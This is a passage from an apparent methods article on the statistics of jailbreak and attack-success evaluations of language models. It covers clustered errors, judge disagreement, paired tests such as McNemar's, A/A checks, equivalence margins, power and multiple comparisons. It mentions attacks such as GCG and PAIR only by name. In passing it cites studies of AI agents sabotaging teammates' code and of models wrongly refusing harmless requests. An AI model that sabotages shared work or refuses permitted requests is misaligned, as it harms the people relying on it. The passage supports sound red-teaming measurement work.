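A team with ten labels for each of 100 requests might put all 1,000 labels into the simple formula. In the half-and-half example, that would give a standard error of 0.016 instead of the correct 0.041, making the interval 2.6 times too narrow. The error arises because the formula is only valid for independent attempts, and ten attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome.

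Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their Wilson intervals this way, with $n$ equal to the number of prompts times the number of seeds. Their appendix gives 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 observations, so a rate of 86% would have an interval of 85.0% to 86.9%. If the seeds always agreed on each prompt, there would be only 1,000 independent observations, and the interval would be 83.7% to 88.0%. The right answer is probably somewhere in between. (Both intervals would be much wider if the main results come from only ten prompts, as the reported rates suggest.)

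The remedy is to average the attempts at each request first, then calculate the standard error from those averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar y_i-\hat p\right)^2}$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the average label for request $i$. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas no longer apply, because, as Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, points out, they assume independent yes-or-no results.

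Different requests can also be related. A set might contain five versions of the same phishing request, or one request in several languages. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. In groups of $m$ equally related requests, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two results from the same group. Suppose 100 requests consist of 20 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the test is about as informative as one with 33 unrelated requests. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to 17.

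Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score varies when test problems share templates, using school mathematics problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed about the same width, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

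Jailbreak requests are probably less alike than variants of one mathematics problem, but nobody seems to have measured how correlated they are. Beyer and colleagues describe the requests in AdvBench as highly repetitive in structure, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero.

If a team knows which requests belong together, it can use clustered standard errors, which Miller adapted from the social sciences. In their simplest form they are

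$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(y_i-\hat p)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the groups and $y_i$ is the result for request $i$. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If the results in a group are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel, but if they move together, they add up to a larger error. On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by a factor of 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

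Another method is to resample whole groups at random, recalculate the rate each time and see how much it varies. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* for a safety test with six paraphrases of each question. The test has 180 prompts on each of two topics, but Kaplan counts only the 30 underlying questions per topic as independent.

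Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. With ten templates, Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave intervals with 85% coverage, well above 51% but still short of 95%. In a second test, on programming tasks from only two software projects, coverage was 53%. To address this, Qiu estimated the correlation from earlier results with more groups and widened the ordinary interval accordingly. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts, but coverage was as low as 76% when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, a kind of rule that many jailbreak tests use.

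Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors failed on small tests. Intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage, but the researchers had generated the data from that same model.

The categories in a jailbreak benchmark are not necessarily clusters in this sense. If a new version of the test would have the same categories in the same proportions, the mix doesn't vary by chance. When Qiu checked this on a set of mathematics problems, ordinary intervals had 58% coverage if the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws and 99% if it was fixed. With a fixed mix, requests in a category are clustered only if they resemble each other more closely than the category itself explains, as near-copies do.

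### What population does the interval describe?

The calculations so far treat the requests as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. A team might instead care only about the requests on its list, for instance if it wants to know whether a patch has fixed 100 known failures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the larger set "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy". The two estimates can be equal but have very different uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the simple formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

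For a fixed list, $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ drops out of the variance because the requests never change. The team can estimate what remains if it makes at least two attempts at each request:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\bar y_i(1-\bar y_i)}{K-1}}$$

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls these two sources data noise and prediction noise. Wang points out that the spread between repeated runs on the same questions reflects only prediction noise, yet some benchmarks report it as the whole uncertainty. This is a mistake for most tests, because their questions are meant to measure a more general ability.

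New attack runs add a third source of variation when an attack, like some versions of GCG, uses one string for every request. Suppose the quality of the string moves the rate by a standard deviation of 5 points. In the half-and-half example, the standard errors would be:

| What the interval covers | $K=1$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 requests, with this string | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Requests like them, with this string | 0.050 | 0.041 |
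| Requests like them, with a newly found string | 0.071 | 0.065 |

The team can't calculate the last row from a single run, because every request in it uses the same string. The team has to repeat the search with new seeds, and three or five searches give only a rough estimate of how much the strings vary.

The phrase "requests like them" is also vague. Test designers rarely draw requests at random, so the interval applies to requests that the same selection process might have produced. As Beyer and colleagues note, a difference between the test requests and real ones adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

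The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses from an MLCommons safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score, including disagreements over particular responses and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide as the usual ones.

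More data can make this problem worse because, with a single judge and a single set of instructions, the interval shrinks around that judge's average, which may differ from the average of all the judges. In a comparison of chatbot answers, Messing found that the usual 95% intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

Using several judges helps more than asking one judge repeatedly. For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that three judges with three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five versions and repeating every verdict eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

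These figures may not apply to jailbreaks because they come from only three judges and from plain prompts, where 94% of the responses were safe. The corrected interval also allows for judges outside the panel, so it is too wide for a team that cares only about the average of its own three judges.

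## How do you test whether a difference is real?

Suppose one attack succeeds on 62 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 54 of the same 100. Whether the difference is real depends largely on how many requests had different outcomes under the two attacks. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap if only ten did, but a plausible one if 38 did. The totals are the same in both cases, so the team has to compare the attacks request by request. It also has to repeat any step that all the requests share, such as a search for one attack string.

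### Comparing only the totals

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the two attacks have the same true success rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if that assumption is true. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. (The p-value is not the probability that the attacks are equally good.)

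If each attack had faced its own random set of 100 requests, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.58\times0.42\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)}\approx0.070$$

where 0.58 is the success rate of both attacks together. The 8-point gap is 1.15 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. Two equally strong attacks would differ by this much in one test out of four.

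But A and B faced the same 100 requests, so neither could have drawn an easier set. The unpaired calculation ignores this. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance between the two sets of results, divided by the number of requests. If both sets have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. Miller works through this case but miscalculates 1/6 minus twice 1/24 as 1/9 instead of 1/12, and so reports a reduction of a third. The same slip affects Miller's estimate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, which should be about 727.

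Pairing can reveal a difference even when the two separate confidence intervals overlap. In *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026), a study of attacks on vision systems, one attack succeeded on 81.6% of video clips (interval 77.2% to 85.6%) and another on 84.5% (80.3% to 88.5%). The paired difference was 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 5.1, which excludes zero.

### Counting the requests that differ

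With one attempt per request, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded. If the attacks are equally strong, each of these is as likely to favour A as B, like a coin flip. Let $b$ be the number that only A won and $c$ the smaller number that only B won. The exact p-value is

$$p=2\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

If A alone succeeded on nine requests and B alone succeeded on one, the p-value is the chance of nine or more heads in ten fair coin flips, doubled to allow for a gap in either direction, which is 2 × 11/1,024, or 0.021. If A alone succeeded on 23 and B alone on 15, the p-value is about 0.26. All the rows below have totals of 62 and 54.

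| Only A succeeded | Only B succeeded | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.0 to 13.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 1.4 to 14.3 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.3 to 15.4 |
| 23 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | −4.2 to 19.9 |
| 46 | 38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | −9.9 to 25.6 |

The exact test is slightly too cautious. The mid-p version counts half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many such tests with fewer than 100 items and recommends mid-p and the Bonett–Price interval, shown in the last column. That interval adds one imaginary request to each of the two counts and two to the total. In the third row, the interval agrees with the mid-p test but not with the exact test, so a team should choose its test before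 seeing the results.

The first two rows are optimistic for attacks that use a random search. Two runs of the same genetic search by Alotaibi and Ahmed had different outcomes on about 15 requests in 100, and two different attacks would probably disagree at least as often. An 8-point gap has an exact p-value below 0.05 only if the outcomes differ on at most 12 of 100 requests. So few differences are more likely when the team sends the same fixed prompts to a model with and without a filter.

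Wang's rule of thumb for results without request-level data is that the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the standard error of a single score. The rule is based on many tests of correct answers. For A and B, it would give a standard error of 4.9 points and a p-value near 0.1.

Larger gaps are easier to distinguish from noise. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared two versions of an attack on the same 100 prompts. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version succeeded on 52% of prompts and the second on 28%, with an exact p-value of 0.000003. That p-value corresponds to 26 prompts on which only the first version worked and two on which only the second did. A test that used only the total successes, ignoring which prompts they came from, would have given a p-value of about 0.0005.

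### Several attempts at each request

If the team makes ten attempts at each request, it can average them first. Suppose A succeeds on seven of ten attempts at one request and B on four. The difference $d_i$ for that request is 0.3, and the overall gap is the average $\bar d$ over all requests. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Repeated attempts can help much more here than they do for a single rate. In the earlier example with half of the success probabilities at 0.1 and half at 0.9, ten attempts reduced the standard error of one rate only from 0.050 to 0.041. Now suppose that A and B both have exactly these probabilities on every request. How hard each request is cancels out of $d_i$, and only the luck of the attempts remains:

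$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09+0.09}{100}}=0.042\qquad\qquad\sqrt{\frac{0.009+0.009}{100}}=0.013$$

With one attempt, a gap would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant. With ten attempts, 3 points would be enough.

This is the best case, because exactly the same requests are hard for both attacks. If A's true advantage varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error cannot fall below 0.020. If the requests that suit A are unrelated to those that suit B, it cannot fall below 0.057 in this example, and the extra attempts barely reduce it.

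Wang's results are closer to the best case. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, without pairing or averaging, two models that score near 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Either method alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. But language models tend to fail on the same programming problems, whereas a jailbreak that uses fiction and one that uses odd characters may succeed on quite different requests.

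A sign-flip permutation test calculates a p-value from the differences. If the attacks are equivalent, swapping the labels A and B on any request would make no systematic difference. Take five requests with differences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.9. Of the 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these numbers, six give a total at least as far from zero as 0.9, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. With 100 requests there are too many combinations to list, so software tries a random selection. With only one attempt per request, a test that uses every combination gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

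The bootstrap gives an interval for the gap. The software draws 100 requests from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. On paired yes-or-no results, none of the bootstrap versions tested reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo has not yet published a validation of the methods for repeated attempts, so a team with a small test might also report an interval from the formula above.

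Both methods have to keep all attempts at the same request together. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robotics study, ran each test scene three times. It warns that its McNemar p-values may be too small because the test treats those runs as independent, so it relies instead on a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes.

### When all the requests share one search

These tests treat requests as the unit of replication, meaning that they count each request as an independent repetition of the experiment. This is reasonable if the attack runs a separate search for every request, as the usual versions of GCG and PAIR do, because the differences between requests then include the randomness of each search.

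Treating requests as independent samples is wrong if one random event affects all of them, as in the versions of GCG that use one string for the whole list. The same problem arises with attacks that train one attacker model and use it for every request, and with defences that train the target model. A test on 100 requests then contains only one search or training run for each side of the comparison.

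Suppose the ASR varies between searches with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two runs of the same attack will then differ by 8 points or more about one time in six, even without any other source of noise. If the weaker string succeeds on almost no requests that the stronger one misses, the McNemar test could give a p-value of 0.02 for such a difference. That would be good evidence that one string is stronger than the other, but not that one attack is stronger, since the same attack produced both strings.

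Wang similarly distinguishes between seeds that control how answers are sampled and seeds that control how a model is trained. Formulas that estimate run-to-run noise from individual questions assume that the random draws affect each question separately, which is true for sampling but not for training.

The remedy is to repeat the shared step and treat the ASR of each run as a single observation. With $R$ runs per side and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, a significant gap must exceed

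$$t\,s\,\sqrt{2/R}$$

The multiplier $t$ replaces the usual 1.96 and is larger because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. For a standard deviation of 4 points:

| Runs per side | $t$ | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 17 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 4 |

The formula assumes that run results are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three runs. A permutation test over runs avoids this assumption, but it needs at least four runs per side. With three runs per side, there are only 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. With four runs per side, the minimum is 0.03.

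These gaps apply only to the team's own list of requests. A claim about similar requests also has to account for the variation between requests. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) does this for PAIR attacks with a two-level bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 repetitions resamples both the search runs and the 60 test items, keeping the items paired across conditions. The three attacker models stay fixed, so the interval does not cover other attackers.

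By contrast, the bootstrap in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* resamples the video clips but always averages over the same three training seeds, so its interval applies only to those three trained models. Resampling the seeds too would help only partly, because a bootstrap over three runs underestimates the standard deviation between runs by about 18% on average.

### One model for requests, runs and judges

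A hierarchical model estimates all these sources of variation together. For yes-or-no labels, it usually describes the logarithm of the odds of success:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+\delta x+u_i+v_{ix}+s_r+g_j+h_{jx}$$

Here $x$ is 1 for attack A and 0 for attack B, so $\delta$ is the difference between them. The other terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from distributions whose widths it estimates:

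- $u_i$ is how easy request $i$ is for both attacks, and $v_{ix}$ is how well it suits one attack in particular.
- $s_r$ is the luck of attack run $r$.
- $g_j$ is how readily judge $j$ labels any response harmful, and $h_{jx}$ is how much more readily it does so for one attack.

The uncertainty of $\delta$ then reflects the number of requests, runs and judges, so 1,000 responses from one search do not count as 1,000 independent observations. The team can convert $\delta$ to percentage points by averaging the predicted success rates, which makes the result easier to read.

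*CyclicJudge* (2026) uses a simpler version for numerical scores, with separate terms for the test scenario, the response and the judge. Every judge scores every response. If the same judges score A and B, any leniency a judge shows equally to both largely cancels out in the comparison. The model above needs $h_{jx}$ because a judge's bias towards one attack does not cancel out.

The statistical model may need a term for the judging method. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) studies judges that rate several items in one prompt, where an earlier rating can influence the next, so its model includes a dependence between consecutive ratings. A jailbreak test can avoid this problem by showing the judge one response at a time.

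Hierarchical models need several examples of everything they generalize over. With only three searches or two judges, the estimated variation depends heavily on the model's assumptions. For most teams, it makes sense to use the model as a check on a simpler analysis. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a paired analysis to compare AI and human reviews of scientific papers, then fitted a model with a random effect for each paper. About a quarter of the variation was between papers, which supported the decision to pair.

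### Judge errors in a comparison

Modelling cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, so the team also needs human labels for some of the responses from each attack. The prediction-powered method introduced earlier for a single rate also works for the gap between two rates. Suppose the judge's labels give an 8-point gap over all the requests. People then label both attacks' responses to a random sample of those requests. On that sample, the gap is 10 points by the judge's labels and 5 by the human labels. The corrected gap is 8 + (5 − 10), or 3 points.

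The corrected gap has its own standard error, which depends mostly on the labeled sample if the judge is poor. Arawjo has built a package with corrected versions of nine common tests. For yes-or-no labels, the package replaces McNemar's test with a corrected paired t-test. It requires at least 50 items with judge scores and 15 human labels, and the human labels must come from a random sample.

Arawjo also found that an uncorrected test can produce false positives even when the judge agrees well with people. In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small bias looks statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the false positives but did not eliminate them.

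Arawjo concludes that nobody should run a test on raw judge scores alone. That seems right for claims about which attack draws more harmful responses. A claim about how often one particular judge flags responses as harmful needs no correction, but it is much less interesting.

### Comparing an attack with itself

An A/A test checks the whole procedure. The team repeatedly compares attack A with itself, using new seeds, and analyses the results exactly as it would for A and B. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the comparisons should be significant at the 0.05 level. If many more are, the analysis underestimates the noise. This often happens when a team counts ten attempts at one request as ten independent observations.

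Kaplan ran this check on 40 configurations of two small models, with each configuration answering every question twice. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons on one set of questions, one on a second set and none on a third. The expected number was two per set, but none is not suspicious because it would happen about 13% of the time. On one of the sets, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points.

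The two sides of an A/A test should differ in every way that A and B will differ in the real comparison, apart from the attack. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If attack A will run on Monday and attack B on Friday, two A runs on Monday would miss this variation.

An A/A test compares runs of the same attack, so ten runs of attack A give 45 pairs. If 8-point gaps are common among those pairs, an 8-point lead over attack B based on one run of each is weak evidence of a real difference. The pairs share runs, so they provide much less information than 45 independent pairs would. An A/A test can't detect a judge's bias towards one attack, because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sides.

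### Showing that there is no important difference

Developers often want to show that a change, such as a lower-precision number format, does not make a model easier to attack. A p-value above 0.05 does not show this, because a small test can produce one even when the difference is large.

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that write code on 164 problems, comparing ordinary teams with teams in which one agent tried to sabotage the others. When a final agent repaired the code, none of the comparisons was significant. The paper concludes that the repair step neutralizes the attack "in a statistical sense". This is a mistake, because the result does not rule out a remaining effect of several points.

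Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data rule it out. The team first chooses a margin, such as 5 points, below which a difference would not matter. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% because the procedure tests the difference against each limit separately at the 5% level.

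Two attacks with identical scores can still fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Suppose each attack succeeds on 58 of 100 requests, including ten on which the other fails. The measured gap is zero, but its 90% interval extends 7.4 points in each direction, which is beyond the margin. At the same rate of disagreement, a measured gap of zero would pass with about 220 requests. Two truly equal attacks would need about 690 requests to have an 80% chance of passing.

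The conclusion depends on the margin as well as the data, so the team should choose the margin before the test. Kaplan instead reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy, and leaves readers to decide whether it is small enough. Kadadekar found that the average flip rates for different types of safety training were within 0.28 points of each other, but because the study had only 15 models, Kadadekar reports "no detectable association" and does not claim equivalence.

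A Bayesian analysis can report the probabilities of all three outcomes. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) develops this approach for comparing two classifiers on several data sets. For the 23-to-15 result, a simple calculation with a flat prior gives a 69% probability that attack A is better by more than 5 points, 29% that the two are within 5 points, and 2% that B is better by more than 5. These probabilities are more informative than a p-value of 0.26, but they depend on the prior.

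### How many requests does a test need?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of requests is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $V$ is the variance of the difference for one request. Without pairing, $V$ is about 0.5 when both rates are near 50%. With pairing and one attempt each, it is roughly the share of requests with different outcomes.

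| True gap | Unpaired, requests per side | Paired, 15% differ | Paired, 40% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,360 | 1,310 | 3,490 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 470 | 1,260 |
| 8 points | 610 | 180 | 490 |
| 10 points | 390 | 120 | 310 |

So 100 requests are too few for the original example. If attack A really is 8 points better, an unpaired test would detect the difference about one time in five. A paired test would detect it about half the time if the two attacks had different outcomes on 15% of requests. A significant result from the unpaired test would also overstate attack A's advantage, because the observed gap would have to be at least 14 points to be significant.

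Kaplan's 35 questions from HarmBench could reliably detect changes in refusals only if they were at least 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving the smallest detectable gap takes four times as many requests. Extra attempts are an alternative, and in one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, ten attempts instead of one reduce the detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Correcting the slip changes these to 12.9 and 6.8.)

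The table assumes that the requests are independent and that each has its own search. If some requests are similar to each other, the test needs more requests than the table shows. If all requests share one search, the team also has to plan how many times to run it, and even 4,360 requests cannot make up for running it only once.

### Many comparisons and lucky seeds

Comparing every pair of ten attacks takes 45 tests. If all ten attacks were equally strong, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 0.05 level on average, and the chance of at least one such pair would be roughly 60%.

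The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, here 45, which gives a threshold of 0.0011. Holm's method controls the same risk and detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Under either method, the 9-to-1 result, with a p-value of 0.021, would almost certainly not be significant.

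Arawjo's simulations favour two less familiar methods, Shaffer's and Romano–Wolf. Shaffer's method uses the fact that if A and B differ, a third attack cannot be equal to both. After the first significant pair among ten attacks, at most 36 of the remaining 44 pairs can be truly equal, so the next threshold is 0.05/36 instead of 0.05/44. The Romano–Wolf method uses resampling to account for the correlation between tests, and Arawjo recommends it for 30 or more items. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. It suits a first search for promising attacks better than a final ranking.

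The result also depends on which comparisons the researchers group together when they correct for multiple tests. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* corrects within groups of three, and acknowledges that this is more lenient than correcting across all of its roughly 30 tests. A p-value of 0.01 would pass the first step of Holm's method in a group of three but fail in a group of 30. *Breaking the Assumptions* makes no correction across its 30 combinations, but it states this and treats the highlighted results as descriptive.

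Correcting for multiple comparisons can affect the conclusions even in a very large test. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. A paired test might have separated the models, but it needs results for individual questions, which were not public.

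The five significant gaps all had an adjusted p-value of 0.0036, which is 36 times 0.0001, apparently the smallest p-value the resampling could produce. If a team used only 500 resamples and corrected for 45 comparisons in the same way, its smallest possible adjusted p-value would be about 0.09, so no gap could be significant at the 0.05 level.

Choosing among seeds causes a similar problem that readers can't detect. The best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the ASR has a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds, a team that reports the best of five runs for its own attack and a single run for the older one will show an average gap of nearly 5 points, even when the two attacks are equally effective. Reporting the average of all five runs solves this. If the attack consists of five tries, the older attack should get five as well.

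Stopping early also makes false positives more likely. A team that checks the p-value five times as the data come in, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

### A published comparison that public data could not settle

Beyer and colleagues applied these ideas to the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier, which comes from a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. The paper claimed that o1 improved on existing models in two ways at once, by complying less often with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones less often. These are the results for both parts, with the counts estimated from a chart:

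| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmful requests, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

Besides the judge's bias against Claude, the last row has another problem. Its claim needs evidence for both parts, but the public results for harmless requests are inconclusive. They would not establish the claim even if the automated judge were perfect, so the conclusion depends on OpenAI's larger internal tests.

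Their tests are unpaired because the chart did not show which requests each model got wrong. A paired test could have given a different result with the same totals. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 requests and Claude refused 28. If both models wrongly refused at least 13 of the same requests, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.041 or less. That much overlap is possible, since some harmless requests sound dangerous enough that any model might refuse them. For the human labels, the gap is only about six responses, and a paired test would be significant only if o1 did better in nearly every case where the two models differed.

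A weaker claim, that o1 is no worse on harmless requests, would also have been easier to support. Its 4-point lead, with a standard error of 2.6 points, rules out a disadvantage of more than about 1 point. The evidence on harmful requests would still depend on whether one trusts the judge or the people.

### An order of work

For a new comparison, a team can combine these methods as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the counting rule, the smallest gap that would matter and every comparison the team intends to make.
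2. Run attack A twice and attack B once on a few dozen requests. This gives a first A/A test and a rough estimate of how often A and B disagree, from which the team can calculate the number of requests.
3. List everything that all the requests share, such as an attack string, a trained attacker or a trained defence. Plan at least four runs of each, and preferably ten.
4. Fix the number of requests, attempts and runs, then alternate between A and B so that changes on the server affect both.
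5. Have people label a random sample of responses from each attack without knowing which attack produced them.
6. Calculate the gap and its interval first, then the p-value. Use McNemar's test for one attempt per request, a sign-flip test over requests for several, and a t-test over runs if the requests share a search. Correct for the number of comparisons.
7. To claim that there is no important difference, compare the 90% interval with the margin from step 1.

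The report should include the results of all runs, the number of comparisons, the original and corrected p-values, and the judge's error rates for each attack. With one attempt per request, it should also give the number of requests on which both attacks succeeded, only A did, only B did, and neither did. Those four numbers let a reader repeat the McNemar test. A file with one row per attempt is better because it also lets readers group similar requests.

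Free software can do most of the calculations from such a file. Chandrahas's evalci runs McNemar, permutation and bootstrap tests, corrects for multiple comparisons and estimates the required number of requests. It also reads the output of two common evaluation programs. Arawjo's evalstats chooses a method automatically, corrects for judge errors and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A smaller package from Bowyer and colleagues, bayes_evals, calculates Bayesian intervals. None of these packages can detect from a table of successes and failures whether all the requests shared one search, so the team has to account for that in its analysis.
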